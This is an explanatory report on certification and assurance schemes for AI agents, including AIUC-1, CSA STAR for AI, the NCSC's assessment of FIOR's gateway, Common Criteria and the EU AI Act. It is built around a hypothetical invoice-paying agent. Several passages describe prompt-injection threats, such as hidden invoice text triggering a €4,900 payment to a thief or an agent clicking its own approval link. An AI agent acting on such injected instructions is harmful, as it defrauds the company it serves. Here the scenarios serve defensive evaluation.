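When the programme launched, the Cloud Security Alliance named Anthropic and the customer-service software companies Sierra and Zendesk as early participants that had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Zendesk was the first to submit both a certificate and an AI-CAIQ. In November 2025, *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) announced that Microsoft was among the first to reach Level 2.

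A company can appear in the registry without having a STAR for AI level. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under "Partner Entries", but no AI-CAIQ or STAR for AI level. Cloud Security Alliance's *Conversational AI* (2025), the entry for a company of that name, lists the same kind of certificate under "STAR Level 2", next to a self-assessment that used the Alliance's older questionnaire for cloud services. The registry also carries the mark of AIUC-1, the certificate for individual agents. A buyer therefore has to open the entry to see which documents it contains.

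In an audit, an outsider samples records and interviews staff, returns each year if the supplier is certified, and can withdraw the certificate. Even so, the unaudited answers may tell a buyer more about the agent, because a completed AI-CAIQ describes how the supplier implements each control, while a certificate gives a page or two on scope. The invoice agent's buyer could pick the five answers that matter most for payments and ask what evidence the auditor saw for each. The buyer would have to ask separately for the results of test attacks, because neither level, as the Alliance describes them, requires anyone to attack the agent.

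## AIUC-1, a certificate for individual agents

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC attacks an agent before it issues a certificate, and tests the agent again every quarter. A supplier can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or either level of STAR for AI without anyone attacking its agent, so AIUC-1 is the most relevant certificate so far for the invoice agent's buyer. But announcements of certification give few details of the results, and the same company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents.

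### What the standard covers

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million in seed funding to build a business combining insurance, audits and certification for agents. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani had been chief operating officer of the model evaluator METR. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC developed the AIUC-1 standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the US research organisation MITRE.

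The standard has six domains. The questions below are examples of what each could mean for the invoice agent.

| Domain | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Can one customer's invoices turn up in another customer's answers? |
| Security | Can hidden text in an invoice start a payment? |
| Safety | Could the agent send a supplier an abusive email? |
| Reliability | Does the agent invent order numbers that aren't in the database? |
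| Accountability | Who answers for a wrong payment, and can they reconstruct what happened? |
| Society | Could somebody use the agent to help with a cyberattack? |

Published counts of AIUC-1's requirements differ. Aguardic, a software vendor, gives 51 in the title of *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), but its explanation of the standard also gives 49. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm, AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so a buyer should ask which version the auditor used.

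Some AIUC-1 requirements are optional. Aguardic lists seven for data and privacy, all mandatory, including one on preventing leaks between customers. It lists a mix of mandatory and optional requirements for security, nine in total, including third-party red-teaming and input filtering. A supplier could therefore be certified without meeting all nine, so the buyer should ask which ones the audit left out.

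The evidence needed also varies. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains. This matters more for a chatbot that talks to teenagers than for an agent that pays invoices.

### How a supplier gets certified

The supplier chooses which agent to certify and hires an audit firm that AIUC has approved. The auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs technical tests that include thousands of adversarial prompts (Sensiba, 2026). The auditor reports on the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate.

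This process can produce all three kinds of evidence a buyer needs: design evidence from the code and configuration, operating evidence from the logs, and adversarial evidence from the attacks. A SOC 2 report usually provides only the first two, and they mostly concern the organisation.

The code review may be the most valuable part for the invoice agent. If an auditor reads the code and confirms that every payment must pass the account-number check, the buyer has good reason to believe that no wording in an email can get around that check. Thousands of failed attacks would be weaker evidence for the same claim. The buyer should ask whether the auditor traced the route from the agent to the bank, since a "review of production code" could mean looking at a few files the supplier picked.

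The attacks, according to Schellman, come from scenarios based on real incidents, so they may miss attacks that nobody has used yet.

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, while the audit is annual. If the supplier changes the model the day after a test, the new version could run for about three months before AIUC tests it, which is still much better than waiting for an annual audit. Zeltser advises buyers to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. They should also ask whether AIUC suspends a certificate when an agent fails a retest, and how long the supplier has to fix the problem.

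### What KPMG disclosed about its agent

In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to obtain AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent KPMG uses internally. According to CFO Dive, the agent interviews the firm's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into insights for client work and other uses.

KPMG reported more than 900 technical tests, including tests for prompt injection, hallucinations, content safety and conversations in high-risk domains. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI in KPMG's US operations, told CFO Dive that the tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. A buyer therefore learns which agent AIUC tested, roughly how many tests there were and that they found no serious vulnerabilities, none of which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show.

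But the announcement doesn't give an attack success rate or the number of tests that were attacks. If all 900 tests had been prompt injections and none had succeeded, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.3%. If the tests had been split equally among KPMG's four named categories, 225 would have been prompt injections and the bound would be 1.3%. Both figures also assume that the tested attacks resemble those the agent will face.

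Even these bounds may be too generous, because "no critical or major vulnerabilities" allows for successful attacks that received a lower rating. KPMG doesn't explain what separates a major vulnerability from a minor one. If a tester got the agent to repeat part of a colleague's interview, one grader might call that minor because the tester already worked for the firm, while another might call it critical because the interview concerned a client's unannounced merger.

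The announcement also omits how much effort the attackers made. A computer could run 900 prompts from a prepared list in a few minutes, while people who study each failure before trying again could take weeks to make 900 attempts. KPMG's total looks small compared with the "thousands" of adversarial prompts that Sensiba describes, though the two firms may count differently. The announcement also leaves out the auditor's name, the underlying model, the agent's tools and the test dates.

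KPMG may have left these details out because few readers of a press release want them. They could be in the audit report, so a client worried about its confidential information should ask to see it. The invoice agent's buyer could learn little from even an excellent result for aIQ Capture, because an agent that interviews colleagues has very different powers from one that can start payments. Tahirkheli herself recommends matching the level of testing to an agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact, and she told CFO Dive that certification doesn't "eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

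### AIUC's conflicts of interest

Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations write the standard, accredit the certifiers and certify the suppliers. AIUC does most of the equivalent work itself.

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | ISO and IEC | AIUC, with advice from a consortium |
| Auditing the supplier | A certifier that the supplier chooses | An audit firm that the supplier chooses |
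| Attacking the agent | Not required | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | The certifier | AIUC |
| Accreditation | An outside body accredits the certifier | AIUC accredits the audit firms |
| Selling insurance for the agent | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

"Accredited" means something different for AIUC-1, because the company that issues the certificates examines the auditors and no outside accreditation body examines the company. As Zeltser puts it, AIUC-1's status as a standard rests on AIUC's own authority.

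Press releases can also make it unclear who did what. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced that Schellman had "conducted" its certification. Under the arrangement Schellman describes, AIUC does the technical testing, but readers of the announcement could easily conclude that Schellman attacked the agents itself.

Zeltser credits Zack Korman with the argument that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC might lose a certification customer and a possible insurance customer if its test were strict, and a standard that few agents could pass would spread slowly. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

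The supplier also has a lot of influence, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and so the supplier decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. The invoice agent's supplier might sell one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them. It could get only the first certified, which can't move money, and truthfully advertise that it has an AIUC-1 certificate.

Suppliers also choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business, and a lenient auditor might accept too small a sample of logs. AIUC's central role is an advantage here, because it runs all the technical tests and suppliers can't choose a more lenient tester. But any weakness in AIUC's tests affects every certified agent.

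A rule against consulting, like the one for accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, would also help. A buyer should ask how much AIUC's staff helped the supplier before testing its agent.

### Whether insurance keeps the tests honest

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument is reasonable because an insurer has to pay claims, whereas a credit-rating agency could collect its fee and lose only some reputation when a bond defaulted. The argument's strength depends on how much insurance AIUC has sold and how much of the risk it keeps.

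There is little public evidence of insurance sales. AgentCertified, a website about agent certification, reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first policyholder backed by AIUC-1 in February 2026. The website is a weak source, and one policy doesn't show how many have been sold. KPMG's announcement doesn't mention buying cover. If a certified company has no policy with AIUC, an incident there would hurt AIUC's reputation, but AIUC would have no claim to pay.

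AIUC's own research suggests that the market for such policies is small. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which had co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies never designed for them. If so, policies designed for agents account for less than a tenth of the exposure, and AIUC's share must be even smaller.

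It is also unclear how much of a loss AIUC would bear. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo, includes a segment on Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors take on insurance risks. If Lloyd's investors back the policies, they will pay most of the claims unless AIUC has agreed to keep a large share. AIUC, a start-up with $15 million in seed funding, would need someone else to carry large risks in any case.

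AIUC's share of insurance losses affects whether it profits from a lenient test. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earns $40,000 from certifying an agent with a weakness that a stricter test would have found. The weakness adds five percentage points to the chance of a $1 million claim, and the premium doesn't allow for it. The expected extra loss is $50,000, so if AIUC bears all of it, the lenient test costs more than it earns. If AIUC bears 10%, its expected loss is $5,000 and the lenient test is profitable. If the supplier never buys insurance, AIUC keeps the whole $40,000.

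Passing the risk to others could also help because investors at Lloyd's would have their own money at stake, which would give them a good reason to examine AIUC's tests before backing its policies. They could also demand information that AIUC would never publish. If a buyer learns that an outside insurer studied the test results and then offered the supplier $20 million of cover at a low price, the buyer has better evidence than the certificate alone.

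Even insurers who bear their own losses can misjudge a new risk. Ambac insured mortgage-backed bonds before 2008 and went bankrupt in 2010 after heavy losses on them. Insurers of agents also have few past claims from which to set a price. The podcast discusses "synthetic loss data", which presumably means simulated losses that stand in for real ones. If the simulations depend on AIUC's tests, the price won't reflect any attack that the tests miss, and AIUC may only find out when claims arrive.

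Insurance thus gives AIUC a real incentive to test carefully, but too little information is public to tell whether this outweighs the incentive to issue certificates. AIUC could make its case much stronger by publishing the total cover in force, the share of each loss it bears and, once there are any, the claims on certified agents.

The supplier's policy may not protect the buyer. If the invoice agent pays €200,000 to a thief, the policy might cover only the supplier's legal liability, up to a limit shared with the supplier's other customers. The buyer's own insurance may not help either. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* describes conventional cover as "silent" and the risks as "largely unpriced". AIUC benefits from this finding because it sells the alternative, but a buyer can ask its own insurer in writing, for free, whether it covers payments made by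 an agent.

### Auditors, members and the STAR registry

AIUC-1 has become better known during 2026. Schellman became its first authorised auditor in February, and the security firm Coalfire (2026) received provisional accreditation in May. Sensiba became fully accredited in November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI software for customer service. Sensiba described itself as one of only a few accredited firms, so suppliers still have few auditors to choose from.

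Certified companies include Harvey, Fin, and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. The consortium that advises AIUC on the standard grew from more than 60 security leaders in February to more than 250 in August, going by announcements from Schellman and KPMG.

In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting companies that hold an AIUC-1 certificate add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its STAR registry. The mark makes certified suppliers easier to find, but the certificate covers particular agents rather than the whole company, so a buyer still has to check that it covers the agent for sale.

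This support is weak evidence that AIUC's tests are difficult, because many of the supporters have a stake in the scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance helped develop the standard, and Schellman and Sensiba sell audits against it. KPMG joined the consortium when it announced its certificate, and Dattani said this opened "the door to a broader assurance relationship". None of this is improper, and new standards need help from experts. But evidence from outsiders would be more convincing. For example, an unconnected laboratory could attack ten certified agents and ten similar uncertified ones and publish the success rates.

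### The AICPA's partnership with AIUC

The most important endorsement came in October 2026 from the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the new offering as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the offering is being piloted and should fully launch in early 2027.

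The combination makes sense because each half covers something the other may leave out. For the invoice agent's supplier, the SOC 2 half could show whether two engineers approve each change, and the AIUC-1 half could show whether the approved version follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

The partnership could also make the auditors more independent, because accountants who break the AICPA's independence rules or sign false conclusions can face professional consequences that don't depend on AIUC. But these rules bind only the accountants, and their opinion doesn't remove AIUC's own interest in the result. If AIUC still runs the attacks, issues the certificate and insures the agent, the adversarial evidence will still come from a company with a conflict of interest.

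Much therefore depends on how the accountant uses AIUC's results. An accountant who simply copies them into a report would be relying on an outside company much as deepdelver accused Delve's auditors of doing. To form an independent judgement, the accountant could choose some of the attacks, watch AIUC run them and check how it graded the results. The AICPA already recognises a similar danger in SOC 2 work, since the Journal of Accountancy has published guidance on the ethics risks of tool providers.

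Buyers should also ask firms in the pilot whether AIUC's testers count as members of the accountant's team. The AICPA's revised definition of the team whose members must meet its independence requirements takes effect on 15 December 2026. If the testers fall within the definition, AIUC may find it hard to insure a supplier whose agent they test. If they don't, the accountant can be fully independent while the testers are not.

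The AICPA helped develop the offering, so it has an interest in its success, but it also oversees the peer reviews that should catch bad audits. Publishing the pass marks and the pilot results, including how many agents failed, would help others judge whether the AICPA is strict enough.

Until the full launch, a buyer can ask the supplier for separate SOC 2 and AIUC-1 reports and check that both describe the same system. If the SOC 2 report covers the supplier's cloud platform and the AIUC-1 report covers an agent tested with a dummy bank account, neither may cover the software that connects the agent to the buyer's real bank.

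## The FIOR gateway, Common Criteria and the assessment of security products

The buyer of the invoice agent can put a separate product between the agent and the bank, so that less depends on the agent. FIOR, a UK company founded in 2025, sells one called AI Gateway, which identifies each agent and blocks actions the agent has no permission to take. In November 2026, FIOR announced that an independent laboratory had assessed 72 claims about the gateway's security and found none unmet. This is good evidence that the gateway is hard to break into, but the laboratory did not set out to test whether the gateway stops bad payments.

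### What NCC Group assessed

Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that each agent gets a cryptographic certificate tied to the hardware it runs on, which makes it difficult for another program to pose as that agent. The certificate also contains limits on what the agent may do, how often, when and over which networks. The gateway checks each action the agent attempts against these limits and the company's policy, and blocks any that falls outside them. For example, the invoice agent's limits might let it read the order database at any time but start payments only during office hours.

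The laboratory, the security firm NCC Group, used Principles Based Assurance (PBA), a method from the UK's NCSC. Assessors examine the evidence for a list of specific claims about a product and report any gaps as risks. The NCSC applies the method to internet-connected products through its Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) service, and approved laboratories do the assessments. There were three approved laboratories when the service launched in July 2025, according to NCC Group (2025).

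NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) contains the standard list of 70 claims, under five themes:

| Theme | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | 19 | The vendor verifies the integrity of third-party components |
| Build environment | 10 | Only authorised staff can change it |
| Deployment and maintenance | 10 | Customers can verify that nobody has altered the software |
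| Communication with customers | 6 | Customers get at least a year's notice before support ends |
| The product's own use, design and operation | 25 | Only authorised users can read the logs |

These claims are more specific than the SOC 2 criteria, for which a company picks its own controls. LiteLLM's build system ran whatever version of its security scanner was newest. An assessor who asked how LiteLLM verified third-party components would have had good reason to question this practice.

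FIOR's list had 72 claims, so it differed slightly from the standard list. BSI's *Inside the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)* explains that vendors may modify claims as long as they don't weaken the principle behind them. A buyer comparing two products should therefore check whether both vendors made the same claims.

Assessors grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. NCC Group found 71 of FIOR's 72 claims met and the other in doubt. Its report, dated 9 November, covers only version 26.2, which FIOR released three days later.

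The assessment is not a certification. Duncan A wrote in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* in December 2022 that the NCSC would issue certificates confirming that an assessment had followed the proper process, but the service launched without them. BSI explains that the NCSC deliberately set no minimum level, because a product that suits a school may not suit a railway. Products that complete an assessment may carry the label "NCSC CRTF – Cyber Resilience Assessed". Without a minimum level, a product with thirty unmet claims could apparently carry it, so a buyer has to read the report.

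### Two claims, from evidence to grade

The claim in doubt concerns accessibility. The NCSC's standard wording requires accessibility testing to demonstrate that the design supports disabled people in "securely installing, using and maintaining the product". The natural evidence is test results against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard for making software work with screen readers and similar aids. NCC Group was not satisfied that FIOR had demonstrated this support, and recommended that it complete such testing.

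"In doubt" means the evidence was insufficient, so the gateway may still be accessible. The claim belongs to a principle about usability, because a product that people struggle to operate can become insecure without any sophisticated attack. For example, an administrator who relies on a screen reader might miss a warning that the payment policy is switched off. Duncan A explains that a product's users have to manage any risk the vendor hasn't shown it is managing. A buyer could therefore ask its own administrators to try the gateway with the accessibility aids they use.

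A second claim in the standard list is that the product protects the integrity of its logs. FIOR's gateway chains and signs its record of every agent action. In a typical design, each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. An assessor could read the design, then watch an engineer alter an entry and see whether the gateway detects it. Accessibility was the only exception among the claims NCC Group graded as met, so it graded this claim as met if FIOR's list kept it.

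For the invoice agent, this would mean that an attacker who got a payment through could not erase the record of it without being detected. But the log would still show the payment as a permitted action by a recognised agent, so someone else would have to notice that the money had gone to a thief.

The weight a "met" deserves depends on the evidence behind it. GRC Solutions' *Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)*, which describes another approved laboratory's service, says assessors may rely on policies, meeting minutes, screenshots, demonstrations or witnessed tests. A screenshot is only design evidence, whereas a witnessed test can show that a control works. NCSC's *Vendor security assessment*, which is guidance for telecoms operators, advises against relying only on a vendor's documents and recommends spot checks and evidence from the product itself. As with STAR for AI answers, a buyer can ask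 what the assessors saw for the claims that matter most.

A buyer should not put much weight on the number of claims met. If NCC Group had a 99% chance of being right about each of the 71 claims, and its errors were independent, there would still be a 51% chance that it was wrong about at least one (1 − 0.99^71).

### Protecting itself and stopping a bad payment

The NCSC states that CRT does not assess how well a product performs its intended function, "security or otherwise". An assessor checks whether an outsider could log in to the gateway without permission, steal its credentials or tamper with its software, but not whether the gateway blocks the payments it should. The claims in the standard list that come closest to covering this are that the vendor has a test plan covering all requirements and fixes the defects it finds. The vendor's own tests of the blocking function therefore get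 some scrutiny, but the laboratory doesn't have to repeat them.

Even if the blocking works perfectly, it may not stop prompt injection. Suppose the policy lets the invoice agent start payments below €5,000, and a hidden line in an invoice causes the agent to send €4,900 to a thief. The agent is genuine and the policy permits the action, so the gateway would stop the payment only if the customer had also restricted which accounts the agent may pay.

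Assessors also consider only a limited threat. NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* describes CRT as testing against a "commodity" threat, which roughly means attackers with widely available tools. Vendors who face a more serious threat are supposed to ask about a separate hardware review. FIOR relies on a security chip in the customer's machine to identify agents, so the assessment probably didn't cover part of what makes those identities trustworthy.

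A functional test would fill the largest gap, and independent tests of AI security products have begun. SecureIQLab (2026) published a plan for one in March. AMTSO, an industry body for security testing, lists it in the gateway and firewall category (*SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0*, 2026). The test started on 4 April and has a publication date of 20 July. FIOR's customers could ask whether its gateway has had a similar test. They could also send the gateway a few hundred forbidden payments in a trial and count how many get through.

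FIOR says that all processing happens inside the customer's boundary and that no information leaves it. This claim also needs checking, because NCC Group's report documents outbound connections to a control plane (the servers from which a vendor manages its product) that FIOR hosts. Biometric Update points out that the report does not specify what data these connections carry.

The explanation may be harmless. The gateway might only be checking its licence or requesting the latest list of known attacks, though even then FIOR would learn when the gateway is running. It would be much worse if the connections carried records of the customer's payments.

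A good grade would not prove that customers' data stays off FIOR's servers. The standard list requires a product to send sensitive data only over trusted connections, and a vendor could reasonably count its own servers as trusted. A buyer should ask for a list of every field the gateway sends and inspect the traffic during a trial. FIOR says the gateway can run in air-gapped environments, which have no outside connection, so the buyer can also block the gateway's connection to the control plane and see what stops working.

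### An assurance case for one payment rule

PBA is a form of assurance case, a structured argument that links each security claim to the evidence for it. *Assurance by Principle* (Spencer, 2023), an independent study of the NCSC's method, traces the idea to safety engineering. After the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, Lord Cullen's inquiry criticised regulations that imposed solutions instead of objectives. Cullen recommended that companies in dangerous industries maintain safety cases, which set out why an installation is safe enough. In the 1990s Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield developed the version that the NCSC uses, known as claims, arguments and evidence.

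Most audit reports leave out the argument. Spencer observes that a Common Criteria evaluation may be rigorous and extensive, but it ties evidence only to low-level claims, and readers often can't see how these claims show that the product is secure. An assurance case has to explain that step. It also has to state its assumptions, which the UK data protection regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, defines as claims that people accept without further backing.

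Suppose the invoice agent's buyer wants to establish that no payment runs without approval. The buyer first needs to define "approval", so the top claim becomes "No payment that the agent drafts reaches the bank unless an employee has approved its amount and destination." The buyer can break this into four smaller claims. The last column contains defeaters, which are conditions that would undermine the argument.

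| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the bank only through the gateway | Network rules, and a test in which the agent tries to connect directly | An old bank password still works from another server |
| The gateway holds every payment until it receives an approval | A code review, and 300 unapproved test payments | Payments go through when the approval service is down |
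| Only an employee can approve | Login settings, and a test in which the agent tries to approve its own payment | Approval links arrive in a mailbox that the agent reads |
| The bank receives exactly what the employee approved | A test that changes the account number after approval | The gateway checks the amount but not the account |

In the argument, the top claim follows from four others: a payment has to pass through the gateway, the gateway waits for an approval, only an employee can give one, and nothing changes afterwards. If the buyer is 95% confident in each of the four, and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only 81% confident that all four hold (0.95^4).

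Looking for defeaters is the most useful part of the exercise. Spencer reports that they became part of the method out of concern about confirmation bias, since people who set out to prove a system safe tend to collect evidence that it is. The third defeater in the table is easy to overlook because the supplier's engineers might test the approval page thoroughly and never notice that the agent, which reads the accounts mailbox, can click the link.

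The case also has a weakness that the evidence in the table cannot fix. An employee might approve a fraudulent payment because the agent wrote a reassuring summary of the invoice, and the buyer would lose the money even though the top claim was still true. The buyer needs a second claim, with its own evidence, that no payment goes to an account outside the supplier's record.

Bloomfield (2024) suggests asking how confident one is in a claim and how that confidence affects the decision. 81% may be enough if the bank caps the agent's payments at €200 a day, but it is far too low if the agent can empty the account.

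### Common Criteria and what a higher level buys

Common Criteria is the older and more formal way to evaluate a security product. The US government launched the first standardised scheme in 1985. Common Criteria replaced it and its European equivalent in the 1990s so that several countries could recognise one evaluation. It is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. The current edition is *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

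The vendor first writes a security target, a document that defines the product, the threats it should resist and the security functions it provides. The target can follow a protection profile, a common set of threats and requirements for a category such as firewalls, if one exists for that kind of product. Profiles make products easier to compare. A licensed laboratory then evaluates the product against the target, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

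Trust Atlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)* describes a scale of assurance levels for evaluations, from EAL1, for a product that a laboratory has functionally tested, to EAL7, for one with a formally verified design. Most commercial products are certified at EAL2 to EAL4. At EAL4 the laboratory sees source code as well as design documents and looks harder for weaknesses than at EAL2.

sec-certs' *TactiGuard PG* (2026) records a recent example. On 18 July 2026 Germany's federal cybersecurity office certified version 1.0.1 of TactiGuard PG, a product from the Danish arm of the defence company Saab, at EAL4. The record names the laboratory and gives 3 as the level of the vulnerability analysis, on a scale of 1 to 5. It lists no protection profile, so a buyer has to read Saab's security target to find out which threats the laboratory considered. The certificate moves to the archive after five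 years.

Saab's certificate comes from EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and a vulnerability analysis at level 3 counts as high. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes documents on evaluation methods and tools so that laboratories in different countries work the same way.

A higher EAL means a more thorough check of what the security target covers, but it doesn't widen the target. If the target for an agent gateway covered logins and logs but not the blocking of payments, an EAL7 certificate would be no evidence that the blocking worked. An EAL2 certificate that covered payment blocking would be more useful to the invoice agent's buyer. Thorough checks can also miss flaws, as they did with the ROCA flaw in certified chips.

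The higher levels take longer because the vendor must write more documents and the laboratory must examine them. Spencer says Common Criteria has a reputation for being costly and time-consuming. Under the traditional schemes, some vendors stayed out because of the expense, and newer products generally had no certificate because of the delays. In 2019 the UK gave up its status as a country that issues Common Criteria certificates. It also phased out a lighter national scheme, launched in 2011, that had attracted complaints about time, cost and "tick box" security.

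### No protection profile for agents yet

No published protection profile appears to fit AI agents or the gateways that control them. AppSW-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Agent Applications* (April 2022) seems to cover "agents" in an older sense, such as small programs on office computers that report to a central server.

Work on AI has started. The Common Criteria users' forum scheduled an hour on evaluations of AI at its workshop in Rome on 28 September, according to the agenda (CCUF, 2026). Three days later, speakers at the International Common Criteria Conference presented a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems in general. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the profile as using traditional penetration testing with a focus on assets specific to AI, whereas most current work tries to exploit the model itself. The profile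 is a proposal, and it may be too general to help much with an agent's permissions.

Another proposal at the ICCC could work under the existing rules. Its presenters would certify a system containing a language model at EAL2 by treating the model as an untrusted component. Deterministic "mediator" components around the model would enforce security, and the laboratory would evaluate those. The invoice agent's account-number check is a simple mediator. This approach seems right for payments because ordinary code is much easier to verify than a model, but the evaluation would not show that the agent reads invoices correctly.

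A gateway vendor doesn't have to wait for a profile either. It could write its own security target, as Saab did, and include the blocking of forbidden actions. The disadvantage is that the vendor would then decide which threats to consider.

### Products that change every few weeks

Fixed requirements make products easy to compare and are hard for a vendor to soften. They also suit buyers who have no time to read a report. But nobody has written such requirements for agent gateways. Spencer also reports a concern among policymakers that organisations choose a certified product over a better one because the certificate deflects blame if something goes wrong.

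Claims adapt more easily to a new kind of product, and FIOR was able to get an assessment only about a year after it was founded. Its chief executive, David Williams, said the process took under six months. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) gives "several months" for another product. The head of Becrypt, whose operating system has also completed an assessment, thinks the method suits today's pace of change better than older schemes do. All three have an interest in making the method look good, and six months is still a long time for a product that changes every three weeks, because it would go through about eight versions in that time.

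Any later release of FIOR's gateway needs reassessment, so a claim-based report goes out of date as quickly as a certificate, but much of the work can carry over. In the standard list, 45 of the 70 claims come under the first four themes, which mostly concern how the vendor develops, builds and supports its software. The NCSC doesn't require vendors to resubmit evidence for these themes if an approved laboratory has already assessed them. A new release would then mainly need reassessment against the other 25 claims, and a small update might affect only two or three of those. Duncan A also expected the method to allow continuous assurance statements, because vendors can build it into their engineering processes.

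Reuse is open to abuse, because a vendor that dislikes one report could go to another laboratory and show customers only the second report. Spencer recommends, and buyers can request, that every reassessment refer to earlier reports on the product, whoever wrote them, and that contracts set a standard price and response time for small updates.

For products that change this often, the claim-based approach is better, provided the buyer sets its own minimum. The invoice agent's buyer could refuse any gateway with an unmet or doubtful claim about logins, credentials or updates, and accept doubts about other claims if the vendor has a date for resolving them. The buyer would also add its own claim about blocking payments and test it itself.

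A gateway can also change more slowly than the agent behind it. If the supplier gives the invoice agent a new model every few weeks, the gateway's account-number check works as before, and nobody has to reassess it. But the check stops protecting the company if an employee connects the agent to a second payment service that bypasses the gateway.

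## EU and US rules on when a supplier's own declaration is enough

FIOR volunteered for its assessment, but EU law sometimes decides whether a supplier may check its own product or must have an independent body do it. The invoice agent will probably not need an outside check, but a gateway like FIOR's probably will, unless its vendor follows official standards in full. The main US scheme, FedRAMP, covers cloud services that federal agencies use and combines the provider's own evidence with outside checks.

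### Internal control and notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. Some are safety parts of products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). Others have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers' invoices, so the invoice agent probably needs no assessment under the Act.

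If the same supplier sold an agent that ranks job applicants, it would need a assessment but could carry it out itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, suppliers use "internal control" for every category in Annex III except biometrics, such as identifying people from camera footage. Biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state for this work. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* and the European Commission's *Annex VII* set out the two procedures.

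| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The supplier verifies its own | The body assesses it, then audits it periodically |
| Technical documentation | The supplier examines its own | The body examines it, and can see training and test data where relevant |
| Tests | The supplier's own | The body can demand more, and must run its own if the supplier's are inadequate |
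| Access to the model itself | No outsider needs it | A last resort, after other means have failed |
| Result | The supplier's declaration | A certificate from the body, as well as the supplier's declaration |

Internal control produces documents that regulators can demand, and a false declaration can lead to penalties, but the buyer gets no independent opinion. Even a notified body's review may not include an independent attack on the system, because the body starts with the documents and may accept the supplier's tests as sufficient.

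Both routes require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but they differ in who decides whether a change is substantial. Under self-assessment, if the supplier of the job-applicant agent replaced its model, it would decide for itself. Under Annex VII, a supplier has to report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides. The supplier must also declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to look for a lenient one.

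### Later deadlines and late standards

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without an assessment until its design changes significantly. A company that buys an agent that screens job applicants in 2028 may therefore get one that nobody, including its supplier, has assessed under the Act.

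The delay was partly because the harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were late. Once the Commission lists one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, a supplier that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A supplier that uses its own methods has to show that they are good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption.

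In 2025, standards bodies were still drafting the standards on quality management (prEN 18286) and AI cybersecurity (prEN 18282). In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council described the Act's standards as delayed. If a supplier claims to follow a harmonised standard, the buyer should check that the Official Journal lists it, because a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

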